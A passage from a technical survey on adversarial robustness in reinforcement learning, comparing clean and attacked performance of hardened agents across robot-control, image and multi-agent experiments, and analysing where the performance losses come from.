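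They therefore looked for the cause of the loss in how networks learn. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones, compared with 100% and 93.8% after ordinary training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network classified about 93% of training images and 43.5% of new ones correctly. Much of the resistance it learned on the training images didn't carry over to new ones.

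Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is a standard remedy for this problem. Yang and colleagues combined it with TRADES, a method that penalises a network when small changes to an input alter its output. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and attacked accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both scores rose, the original network can't have been at the limit of a necessary trade-off. On CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller and left clean accuracy at 86.4%, more than seven points below an ordinary network. The rest of the gap may also come from learning, but the experiment can't establish that. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

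### Decisions that follow one another

An agent's actions affect the situations it meets later, so a single false observation can do lasting damage. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an attacker to this model. In the resulting state-adversarial Markov decision process, the attacker sees the true state $s$ and shows the agent a state from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent chooses its action based on the state it is shown, but the reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state.

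A simplified version of their worked example has two states, with a robot in either a corridor or a workshop. At each step the robot can stay or switch rooms, and it earns one point if the step ends in the workshop. With a discount of γ = 0.99, earning a point at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The robot's only sensor tells it which room it is in, and the attacker can falsify every reading.

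| Robot's rule | Clean return, starting in corridor / workshop | Attacked return, starting in corridor / workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the sensor: enter the workshop and stay | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Always stay | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Always switch | 50.25 / 49.75 | 50.25 / 49.75 |
| Toss a coin | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

The trusting robot acts perfectly when its sensor works. Under attack, the sensor shows the wrong location, so the robot stays in the corridor and leaves the workshop. A robot that plans for the attack should not always switch when it sees "corridor".

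An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every state and needs no randomness. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither property is guaranteed under attack. In the example, no fixed rule does at least as well as the coin from both rooms, and no policy of any kind is best from both. To earn 100 from the workshop under attack, the robot must stay whatever its sensor shows, but then it can never leave the corridor if it starts there. A robot that always switches does better from the corridor and worse from the workshop, so choosing between the two policies requires deciding which starting state matters more.

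Suppose the robot follows its sensor with probability $c$, where $c$ is at least one half, and otherwise does the opposite. Its clean return is $100c$ and its return under attack is $100(1-c)$, so each point it gains under attack lowers its clean return by one point.

But this applies only to a robot without memory, because the policies in the theorem respond only to the current observation. If the robot knows where it started and remembers its moves, it can ignore the sensor and earn 100 under attack. In a less predictable environment, its record of those moves would gradually become unreliable, but memory or a second sensor could still reduce the loss.

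Zhang and colleagues also show that an attack can reduce the return by at most a constant times the largest change it can cause in the agent's action probabilities. This limit is the reason for training an agent to act consistently when its observations change slightly. However, the limit is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the constant is about 19,800, while the return cannot exceed 100. The limit is therefore informative only if an attack shifts the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. Acting consistently also does not guarantee a high return, since the coin-tossing robot is perfectly consistent and gets half of the available reward.

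An agent that acts consistently under small changes to its observations can still choose the wrong action. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that must cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. Suppose the narrow bridge is worth 10 points and the wide one 8 when observations are accurate, but 2 and 7 when they are falsified. An agent that plans for the worst case takes the wide bridge and gives up 2 points when its observations are accurate. A network whose choices were stable under small changes would still prefer the narrow bridge unless its training took account of falls. The paper distinguishes weakness caused by an unsmooth network from weakness caused by the environment's dynamics, and a smoother network removes only the former. To expose agents to long-term damage of this kind,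 *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the agent and an attacker alternately.

The lack of a best policy is specific to attacks on observations. If an adversary instead changes how the environment responds, and can choose the worst response separately for each state and action, there is a policy that is best from every state, as *ORVIT* (2025) explains. That policy can still perform worse than a non-robust one when there is no adversary. For example, a strong wind on the narrow bridge could also make the wide one the best choice in the worst case, but the detour would take longer in calm weather.

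### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that such conflicts are rare. Their main assumption is that the attacker can never make a state look like one that calls for a different action. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, the assumption says that

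$$\arg\max_a Q^*(s',a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } s$$

An agent that follows the ordinary optimal policy takes the best action for the false state it sees. That action is also best for the true state, so the attack does not lower the agent's return. Since no policy can achieve a higher return under attack than the best possible clean return, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy.

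The corridor robot clearly violates the assumption, because its two rooms require opposite actions and the attacker can swap them. The assumption is also very demanding in any environment whose states form an unbroken continuum. Small steps can connect any two states, so if the best action never changed within a step, the same action would be best everywhere. If the states instead fall into clusters too far apart for the attack to cross between them, the assumption can hold exactly even in a task where the best action varies. Yang and colleagues found a similar separation in images.

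Li, Zhang and colleagues recognise that the assumption looks implausible but argue that exceptions are few. They prove that, if $Q^*$ is continuous almost everywhere, every exceptional state lies within reach of a tie between best actions or of a rare discontinuity. They estimate that such states make up a share of around $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in a state. That estimate suits ties or discontinuities at isolated points. But where a region in which "left" is the best action meets one in which "right" is best, the exceptional states form a strip along the border, and its share shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On a square of side 1 with a border down the middle, the strip covers 2% of the area at an attack strength of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, whereas $\varepsilon^2$ is only 0.01%.

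A small area can also be visited often. For example, a robot that balances a pole spends much of its time near the border between pushing left and pushing right. In a team, an attacker who can rewrite messages will often violate the assumption, because a message is useful mainly when it changes what the receiver should do. Uncertainty about whether a teammate is hostile can also violate it.

If the two optima do coincide, it is puzzling that ordinary training produces such fragile agents. The explanation that Li, Zhang and colleagues offer concerns how training measures error. Deep Q-learning trains a network $Q$ to estimate $Q^*$ by reducing the Bellman error, the mismatch between two estimates of the same return:

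$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right] - Q(s,a)$$

The Bellman infinity-error is the largest Bellman error over all states. The usual methods keep the Bellman error small on average, but an attacker looks for the states where it is large. For example, if states lie on a line from 0 to 1, an agent might choose wrongly only in 100 intervals, each 0.00001 wide and spaced 0.01 apart. Without an attack, it errs in 0.1% of states, but an attacker who can shift an observation by 0.01 can always reach one of those intervals. If the estimate is within δ of $Q^*$ everywhere, the agent can prefer a worse action only when that action's true value is within 2δ of the better one's.

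Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that small average errors in $Q$ can leave almost every state open to attack in this way, and train their agents to minimize a workable substitute for the largest Bellman error. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the analysis to methods that learn a policy directly. If this explanation is right, an ordinary agent is fragile because it has learned the optimal policy imperfectly, and better learning could improve its robustness without lowering its clean performance.

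Problems in learning can make adversarial training reduce clean performance even when the optimal policy requires no trade-off. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) restrict the attacker to showing the agent states that have the same best action as the true state, so the same policy is optimal with or without the attacker. Yet on four simulated robots, adversarial training gave clean returns 32% to 72% below those of ordinary training.

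Their explanation is that both methods improve a policy by small steps and stop when no small step helps. Ordinary training tends to stop at policies that earn a lot but are fragile. Training against the strongest attacker adds many more stopping points, where policies are robust but earn little, because the intermediate policies on the way to better ones score badly under attack. They prove that even with two states and two actions, adversarial training can settle on a policy that achieves less than half of the ordinary policy's improvement over the worst possible policy. Their remedy adjusts the attacker's strength during training, and they report that it consistently gives better clean and attacked returns than plain adversarial training.

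That improvement is good evidence that training caused some, though perhaps not all, of the loss. The experiments limited the size of attacks, which does not guarantee that the best action stays the same. A robot's best motor command usually changes a little with any change in its position, so the optima probably don't agree exactly for these robots.

### Three sources of loss

Some of the loss is unavoidable, however the agent is trained, when an attacker can make two situations that call for different actions look alike and the agent has no other way to tell them apart. Memory, another sensor or protected messages might recover this part, because they change what the agent knows. To show that a loss is unavoidable in this sense, a developer needs an argument about the task, like the one for the corridor robot, and not just a large measured loss.

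An overly broad threat model reduces performance when the training attacker can do things that no real attacker could. In the example of the reliable and weak numbers, suppose real attackers can change each number by only 0.015, a quarter of the strength in the theorem. A classifier that suitably weights the reliable number against the average is right 99.9% of the time without an attack and 97.9% of the time under attack. A classifier trained to withstand the full 0.06 uses only the reliable number and is right 95% of the time in both conditions. Training against the stronger attack therefore lowers clean accuracy by almost five points and makes the classifier less robust to the attack it will actually face.

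A threat model can also cover the wrong changes. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested Atari-playing agents on game images altered by brightness changes, blurring, small rotations and similar effects. Adversarially trained agents were more vulnerable to several of these changes than ordinarily trained agents were. Narrowing the permitted attacks may restore clean performance, but developers still have to test agents against disturbances outside the threat model.

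Imperfect learning is responsible for the loss of clean performance when a better policy exists under the same threat model but training fails to find it. Too little data, poor generalisation and an attacker that is too strong too early can all cause this. Developers can test for it by changing only the training and keeping the evaluation attacks fixed. If clean performance rises and performance under attack doesn't fall, at least that much of the loss was avoidable. If no change helps, a method nobody has tried may still avoid the loss.

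All three can occur in the same team, and hardening can turn an avoidable loss into an unavoidable one. A cook with a false view of the pot could still act correctly if its partner told it whether the pot was full. If training has taught the cook to ignore its partner, it must either check the pot each time or risk a wasted trip.

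## How much single agents lost in robust reinforcement learning

A single agent has no partners, so if adversarial training lowers its clean performance, it has lost skill, not coordination. Single-agent losses therefore give a rough idea of how much skill each member of a team might lose, apart from any change in how the members work together. In published measurements, the change in clean score ranges from a small gain to a loss of almost half.

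In the earliest experiments below, Pinto and colleagues pushed on the bodies of simulated robots, using their method RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning). *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) altered the engine commands of a simulated lunar lander. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) made small changes to photographs of gestures that control a robot. In June 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues falsified the observations of simulated robots. They tested their own method, VALT, and reran ATLA, the 2021 method that trains an agent and an attacker alternately.

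| Method and year | Task | Training attack and its limit | Clean score, ordinary → hardened | Change | Attacked score, ordinary → hardened | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL, 2017 | InvertedPendulum | Force on the pendulum | 1,000 → 1,000 | 0% | Plotted only | Best of 50 |
| RARL, 2017 | HalfCheetah | Force on torso and feet | 5,093 → 5,444 | +7% | Plotted only | Best of 50 |
| RARL, 2017 | Swimmer | Force on the body | 358 → 354 | −1% | Plotted only | Best of 50 |
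| RARL, 2017 | Hopper | Force on the foot | 3,614 → 3,590 | −1% | Plotted only | Best of 50 |
| RARL, 2017 | Walker2d | Force on both feet | 5,418 → 5,854 | +8% | Plotted only | Best of 50 |
| Action attacks, 2020 | Lunar Lander | Actions, ℓ1 limit of 1 | 2.21 → 2.21 | 0% | 0.74 → 2.39 | Mean of 7 |
| Action attacks, 2020 | Lunar Lander | Actions, ℓ2 limit of 1 | 2.21 → 1.74 | −21% | 0.60 → 2.00 | Mean of 7 |
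| ResNet50, 2022 | Gestures | Pixels, 4 brightness steps | 93.5 → 68.6 | −27% | 2.3 → 77.0 | Mean of 5 |
| ViT-Large with AWP, 2022 | Gestures | Pixels, 8 brightness steps | 85.9 → 88.9 | +3% | 20.8 → 89.7 | Mean of 5 |
| ATLA, rerun in 2025 | HalfCheetah | Observations, 0.15 | 5,917 → 5,082 | −14% | −128 → 3,504 | Median run |
| ATLA, rerun in 2025 | Hopper | Observations, 0.075 | 3,018 → 3,484 | +15% | 871 → 1,806 | Median run |
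| ATLA, rerun in 2025 | Walker2d | Observations, 0.05 | 3,895 → 3,948 | +1% | 540 → 2,359 | Median run |
| ATLA, rerun in 2025 | Ant | Observations, 0.15 | 5,628 → 5,433 | −3% | −404 → 2,408 | Median run |
| VALT-EPS, 2025 | HalfCheetah | Observations, 0.15 | 10,985 → 6,027 | −45% | −51 → 4,647 | Median run |
| VALT-EPS, 2025 | Hopper | Observations, 0.075 | 3,199 → 3,297 | +3% | 2,979 → 3,212 | Median run |
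| VALT-EPS, 2025 | Walker2d | Observations, 0.05 | 5,866 → 5,901 | +1% | 337 → 3,442 | Median run |
| VALT-EPS, 2025 | Ant | Observations, 0.15 | 6,583 → 6,332 | −4% | −1,953 → 1,487 | Median run |

(Scores are returns, except for gestures, where they are percentages of images classified correctly. The attacked scores for ATLA and VALT-EPS are the lowest averages over eight kinds of attack.)

### Forces and altered actions

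RARL barely lowered clean return on any task. The average over all 50 runs, which reflects bad runs as the best run does not, was also higher after adversarial training on the four harder tasks. Pinto and colleagues note that on tasks such as Walker2d, ordinary training produces a stable gait in only a small fraction of runs. They argue that the attacker helps by steering the robot into the situations it handles worst.

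A change in training also has more room to help when the ordinary agent falls far short of the best possible return. The ordinary HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, earned 5,093 in 2017, while an ordinary one trained with a newer algorithm, SAC, earned 10,985 in experiments by Nakanishi and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two simulations may not be identical, but the adversarially trained robot of 2017 would seem to have lost half its clean return if compared with the newer one.

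Nakanishi and colleagues mention later studies in which RARL sometimes settled on poor solutions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) compared RARL with a method that trains a policy against a group of attackers. It tested the trained policies under three conditions, with ten seeds: no disturbance, random noise on the policy's actions, and a new attacker trained against that policy. RARL's policies coped relatively well with the noise, but the group-trained policies did better against the new attackers.

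In the Lunar Lander experiments, the attacker changed the agent's commands directly. The craft has two controls, one for the main engine and one for the side engines, and each takes a number between −1 and 1. At every step, the attacker starts from the command the agent has chosen, moves it towards commands that the agent's own policy rates as unlikely, and then shrinks the change to fit a limit. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the changes to the two controls, the two limits are

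$$\ell_1:\ |d_1| + |d_2| \le 1, \qquad \ell_2:\ \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2} \le 1$$

Although both limits are nominally 1, the ℓ2 limit permits every disturbance that the ℓ1 limit does, and more. An attacker that disturbs both controls equally can shift each by 0.5 under ℓ1 but by 0.71 under ℓ2. If the agent has set the main engine to −0.6, which means off, adding 0.5 leaves it off, while adding 0.71 fires it at just over half power. Tan and colleagues attribute the greater difficulty of ℓ2 training to attacks that spread over both controls, but the ℓ2 attacker is also stronger.

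Agents trained against ℓ1 attacks kept their whole clean reward, while those trained against ℓ2 attacks lost about a fifth, dropping from 2.21 to 1.74. A score above 2.5 means that the craft landed and switched off its engine, and a score between 1 and 2.5 means that it landed with the engine still running, so the drop could reflect wasted fuel more than extra crashes. The scores have standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.63, and if these describe differences among the seven agents, chance could also easily explain the drop.

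Both kinds of hardened agent scored higher under attack than without it. They had trained for 15,000 episodes with an attack at every step, so they may have learned to compensate for a disturbance that was missing from the clean test. Their protection is less certain than the table suggests, because the test attack used the same procedure as the training attack rather than a newly trained opponent.

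### False observations

Nakanishi and colleagues let the attacker shift each number in a robot's observation by up to a fixed amount. They tested every agent against random noise, several hand-designed attacks and four attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

VALT hardens an agent without extra simulation. In ATLA, the attacker learns by playing its own episodes, which roughly doubles the amount of simulation. A VALT agent already estimates the return that follows from each action, and the method uses those estimates to work out which false observations would hurt most. Let $V(s,\tilde{s})$ be the estimated return if the true state is $s$ but the agent acts on the false state $\tilde{s}$. One version, VALT-SOFT, uses the estimates to train a separate attacker network, which learns to choose false states with approximately this probability:

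$$\nu(\tilde{s} \mid s) \propto p(\tilde{s} \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{V(s,\tilde{s})}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $p$ spreads the probability evenly over the permitted false states. With a small $\alpha$, nearly all of it falls on the most harmful state, and with a large $\alpha$ the attack approaches random noise. The other version, VALT-EPS, shows the worst false state it can find a fixed share of the time and a random one otherwise.

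On three of the four robots, VALT-EPS changed the clean return by no more than 4%. Changes that small may be noise, because each score comes from 20 episodes of a single agent, taken from the median run. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the ordinary agent's return had a standard deviation of 1,852 points between episodes, about seven times the apparent loss of 251 points.

On HalfCheetah, the clean loss was 45% with VALT-EPS and 14% with ATLA, but the VALT-EPS robot earned more than the ATLA robot both without attacks (6,027 against 5,082) and under the worst attack (4,647 against 3,504). The VALT-EPS loss is larger because its baseline is higher. VALT builds on SAC, whose ordinary agent earned more than that of PPO, the older algorithm ATLA builds on. The ordinary PPO agent earned 5,917, so VALT-EPS would show no loss against it. On this task, hardened agents have improved since 2021, but ordinary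 agents have improved more. The other three robots had little or no clean loss.

Some of the HalfCheetah loss may be unavoidable at this attack strength. Random noise within the same limit cut the ordinary SAC robot's return from 10,985 to 6,411, while the VALT-EPS robot still scored 5,900. Almost all of the ordinary robot's lead therefore depended on accurate readings. A better policy for noisy readings might exist, but a fast gait that needs precise timing would be hard to maintain when any reading may be wrong.

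On Ant, the ordinary robot was more fragile and had no advantage without noise. Random noise reduced its score from 6,583 to 996, whereas a VALT-SOFT robot scored 6,719 without noise and 6,552 with it.

On Walker2d, one large loss was clearly due to imperfect learning. Nakanishi and colleagues also trained SAC agents alternately with a PPO attacker. Without attacks, these agents earned a return of only 3,493, 40% less than ordinary SAC agents, although their training used more than four times as much simulation in total. A simpler method, which penalises the agent for changing its action when its observation changes slightly, earned 5,840 without attacks and never less than 5,180 under attack. The task and the threat model were the same, so neither can explain the 40% loss. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that alternating training makes it hard to keep the agent and the attacker in balance.

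The clean cost and the protection give the break-even share of attacked episodes, $q$, at which ordinary and hardened agents earn the same on average:

$$q = \frac{\text{clean cost}}{\text{clean cost} + \text{protection}}$$

On HalfCheetah, hardening with VALT-EPS lowers return by 4,958 without attacks and raises it by 4,698 under the worst attack, so it improves average return only if more than 51% of episodes are attacked. For VALT-SOFT on Walker2d, which had a return of 5,604 without attacks and 4,981 under the worst one, the threshold is about 5%. These thresholds assume that every attack is the worst one tested and that return captures all the harm. If a fall could destroy the robot, hardening would be worthwhile even if attacks were less frequent.

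### Photographs and driving

In 2021, Lechner and other colleagues concluded that adversarial training was not ready for robot learning because the lost accuracy made robots worse overall. The 2022 experiments tested whether newer techniques changed that conclusion. They covered 456 models and three tasks. All three tasks used supervised learning from recorded examples instead of reinforcement learning.

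The techniques were larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. This helps robustness carry over to new data.

For the gesture task, Lechner and colleagues started from pre-trained networks and trained them further on 2,029 photographs, holding back a tenth for validation. Each photograph represented one of three commands: idle, enable or disable. Training attacks could change each pixel by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 brightness steps, and the researchers then tested every network against attacks with a limit of 8 steps. Some results for ResNet50, a conventional network, and ViT-Large, a much larger transformer, follow.

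| Training attack | ResNet50, clean (%) | ResNet50, attacked (%) | ViT-Large, clean (%) | ViT-Large, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 2.3 | 85.9 | 20.8 |
| 1 step | 86.1 | 18.9 | 89.9 | 35.3 |
| 2 steps | 76.0 | 55.3 | 89.6 | 67.1 |
| 4 steps | 68.6 | 77.0 | 71.0 | 77.4 |
| 8 steps | 51.8 | 60.7 | 47.2 | 58.0 |
| 4 steps, with AWP | 67.7 | 75.0 | 86.3 | 73.9 |
| 8 steps, with AWP | 41.4 | 47.6 | 88.9 | 89.7 |

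(Attacked accuracy can exceed clean accuracy here because the experimenters measured it on held-out photographs from the original collection, and measured clean accuracy on 459 newly taken ones.)

ResNet50's clean accuracy fell steadily as the training attacks grew stronger. ViT-Large lost no clean accuracy with weak attacks, but its clean accuracy collapsed with strong ones. Adding adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) at 8 steps raised it from 47.2% to 88.9%, so the training method caused most of the collapse. The best ordinary network, a small transformer, still had the highest clean accuracy, at 94.1%.

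ResNet101 had some of the worst scores. When trained against attacks of 4 or 8 steps, it scored about 42% on the new photographs and 44% under attack. A network that always answered "idle" would score 41.4% on the new photographs and about 45% on the original collection. The trained networks had apparently stopped telling the gestures apart, so their scores don't measure a trade-off, and the 44% under attack is no evidence of robustness.

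Lechner and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the loss in clean accuracy still outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude. The gesture scores do not support this when measured in percentage points. With attacks of 4 steps, ResNet50 lost 25 points of clean accuracy and gained 75 under attack. The conclusion could still hold where attacks are rare. If about 3% of images were attacked, ResNet50's expected loss would be ten times its expected gain. Elsewhere in the paper, Lechner and colleagues compare the loss with the improvements from the newer techniques, a different claim that fits some of the evidence better.

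That evidence comes from a robot that chose among seven movements using 541 laser distance readings. The experimenters used a method that formally guarantees the robot will never drive forwards into an obstacle, rather than ordinary adversarial training. At stricter levels of the guarantee, more readings count as obstacles. On physical robots, acceptable behaviour had required about 80% validation accuracy. The standard network's accuracy fell from 83.2% without a guarantee to 76.3% at the middle level and 51.8% at the strictest. A network with about 16 times as many parameters scored 78.5% and 53.9% at those levels, so it recovered only about two points of losses of about seven and 31.

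In the remaining task, networks learned to steer a car from a human driver's camera recordings, and the experimenters counted how often the car left the road in simulation. Each combination of network and training attack drove 200 runs in summer and winter conditions, which the training data included, and 200 in autumn and at night, which it did not. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 familiar runs without a crash, while no network trained against the larger attacks could drive safely. Bigger networks and transformers coped better with strong training attacks, but smoother activation functions made driving worse. No attacker was present in these runs, so they show how much adversarial training worsened normal driving but not how well it protected against attacks.

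### Losing other kinds of robustness

Adversarial training made every type of network perform worse in the autumn and night runs, particularly in autumn. It had made the networks more resistant to tiny pixel changes but less able to cope with a change of season.

Korkmaz found something similar in reinforcement learning. The experiments compared ordinary Atari agents with agents hardened by two methods. SA-DDQN penalises a network if a small change to the picture could make a different action look best. RADIAL calculates upper and lower limits on each action's estimated return over all permitted pixel changes, and penalises overlaps that could lead to a bad choice. The measure of damage was

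$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{score on altered images}}{\text{clean score} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

so 0 means no damage and 1 means total collapse. The average damage over ten runs was as follows.

| Change to the image | Bank Heist: SA-DDQN | Bank Heist: RADIAL | Bank Heist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
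| Compression artefacts | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Almost every agent collapsed, so these scores don't show that ordinary agents are more robust. The clearest difference favours a hardened agent, since blur ruined the ordinary Bank Heist agent and left the SA-DDQN agent unharmed. Korkmaz set the size of each change using ordinary agents and kept it for the hardened ones. Most changes were large enough to ruin both, which made any difference between them hard to see.

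The evidence against the hardened agents comes from further tests that varied the size of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness value destroyed the hardened agent's performance but barely affected the ordinary agent's. The ordinary agents were also more robust across a wide range of settings for brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. They were still far from robust in general, since rotating the Bank Heist picture by 1.4 degrees reduced an ordinary agent's score to almost nothing.

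Korkmaz argues that adversarial attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them protects agents from changes of that kind and leaves them more exposed to others. Changes in brightness and contrast, for example, alter the broad pattern of light and dark. An agent that had learned to ignore fine detail would not be harmed when blur removes it, which fits SA-DDQN's result in Bank Heist. But blur ruined the RADIAL agent's performance in the same game, so the explanation doesn't cover every case. The supporting measurements also describe only how each change affects the images, not which features the agents use.

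These results are consistent with the claim that the two hardening methods resist changes of up to a set size in each pixel. But they also mean that an agent can keep its clean score, pass its attack tests and still be worse than an ordinary agent when the screen is slightly brighter. The damage measure compares each agent with its own clean score, so it can't show whether hardening lowered that score.

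Training against forces had the opposite side effect. When Pinto and colleagues changed the weight of their robots and the friction of the ground after training, the adversarially trained robots coped significantly better than the ordinary ones. A heavier torso or a slippery floor affects a robot's movement much as an unexpected push does, while brighter pixels and autumn leaves have less in common with the tiny, precisely chosen pixel changes in the training attacks.

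### Why the losses differ

Part of the difference comes from what the attacker can change. If it pushes a robot or alters a command, the next observation still shows what happened, so the agent can correct for it. If it falsifies the observation, the agent may not know that anything needs correcting. The agent can protect itself by relying less on its observations, and it loses little performance if it can do the task without precise ones. The results suggest that this is possible on some tasks, such as Hopper and Walker2d, but not on others, such as HalfCheetah.

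Attack strength also matters, but the limits in the table have no common scale. A shift of 0.15 in a joint reading cannot be compared with four steps of pixel brightness, and even the two limits of 1 on the lander allowed attacks of different power. Walker2d's limit was a third of HalfCheetah's, which could explain why it lost less, but Ant faced the same limit as HalfCheetah and lost almost nothing. All of the training attacks had a limit. Without one, an attacker who falsifies observations could make an agent's sensors as useless as the corridor robot's.

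Simulated control also offers more training data than real perception. A HalfCheetah agent observes 17 numbers and can train for a million steps in the same simulator later used to test it. The gesture networks had only about 1,800 training images, each 256 by 256 pixels (nearly 200,000 numbers), and were tested on newly taken photographs. Robustness learned from so few examples may not carry over to new ones, which would explain why larger pre-trained networks and AWP recovered so much clean accuracy.

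Many multi-agent experiments resemble the simulated robots more than the gesture task, because the agents observe short lists of numbers and can practise almost without limit. It is therefore reasonable to hope that such teams will lose little individual skill. But the HalfCheetah results show that a weak ordinary baseline can easily hide a large loss, and teams that use cameras may face the larger losses seen with images.

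## Choosing which teammates the training treats as hostile

The attackers in the single-agent experiments altered forces, commands or sensor readings. In a team, the attacker may control a teammate, and then caution can also weaken coordination, as it did for the cook that learned to ignore the counter. A cook should use what a loyal partner leaves there and avoid what a hostile partner leaves, but it may not be able to tell which is which. Whoever trains the team must decide how many members the attacker controls during training and whether the others can work out which ones.

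A small game from *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) isolates this conflict. Two agents each pick one of two actions, 100 times. In one state they score if their actions match, and in the other if they differ. A loyal pair can settle on fixed choices and score every time. But an agent with fixed choices may never score with a hostile partner that can predict them. Its best defence is to choose at random, which scores half the time whether the partner is hostile or loyal.

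An adversarial teammate can do more damage than a missing one. In *AdverSAR*, two searchers trained as a pair took 1,625 steps on average to find their targets. In a team of three trained together, two searchers failed to finish within 18,000 steps after an adversary replaced the third. The comparison is not quite fair, because those two had learned to search as part of a trio. Replacing the third searcher with an idle one would show how much of the failure came from the adversary's actions.

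### The price of suspicion

Suppose an agent can either rely on its partner or guard against it, with these invented payoffs per round:

| Agent's choice | Partner loyal | Partner hostile | Average if 90% of partners are loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rely | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Always guard | 6 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Rely on loyal partners, guard against hostile ones | 10 | 4 | 9.4 |

Guarding against a loyal partner scores 4 points less than relying on it, and relying on a hostile partner scores 24 points less than guarding against it. An agent that can't tell partners apart should rely on all of them, which earns 7 points per round. Knowing each partner's type would add 2.4 points per round.

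If $q$ is the probability that the partner is hostile, relying is better as long as

$$10(1-q) - 20q > 6(1-q) + 4q$$

which means $q$ below 1/7, or about 14%. An agent that maximises its worst case ignores $q$. It guards because 4 is better than −20, and it would still guard if only one partner in a million were hostile.

### Every other agent hostile

M3DDPG, a method from 2019, applies worst-case reasoning to the whole team. It builds on MADDPG, in which each agent learns with the help of a critic, a network that estimates the agent's return from everyone's observations and actions. *ROMAX* (2021) gives the objective of M3DDPG as

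$$\max_{\theta_i}\ \min_{a_{-i} \in \mathcal{B}_{-i}} Q_i(o, a_i, a_{-i}), \qquad a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$$

Here $Q_i$ is agent $i$'s critic, $o$ is all the observations, and $\theta_i$ are the parameters of its policy $\mu_i$. The other agents' actions are $a_{-i}$, and $\mathcal{B}_{-i}$ limits how far the calculation may change them. Every agent trains as if all its teammates were hostile.

Finding the worst combination of actions exactly is usually intractable, so M3DDPG instead moves the other agents' actions one step in the direction that lowers $Q_i$ fastest. According to *ROMAX*, this finds only a locally bad combination, so the agent may still do badly against opponents that behave very differently. For example, a teammate's intended action might give the agent an estimated return of 10. If a small step to the left lowers that to 8, while a longer move to the right, also within the limit,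 would lower it to 2, M3DDPG may prepare the agent only for a return of 8. *ROMAX* replaces the single step with a convex relaxation, an easier problem whose minimum is never above the true one. That minimum may be below the true one, however, so the agent may prepare for a return of 1 when the worst possible is 2.

Calculating the worst case more accurately does not make it more likely that all the teammates are hostile. If each of four teammates independently had a 10% chance of being hostile, all four would be hostile in one episode out of 10,000, and none would be in about 66% of episodes. An agent trained only for the case where all its teammates are hostile gains little during training from learning to use their help.

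The assumption can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, point out that some tasks are too hard or impossible for one productive agent. If it takes two cooks to lift a pot and one always refuses, nothing the other does earns a reward, so no action looks better than any other. Li, Guo and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tested M3DDPG on fully cooperative tasks, where its policies would not converge if the limit on the changes was large. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) remarks that M3DDPG improves results only on adversarial tasks.

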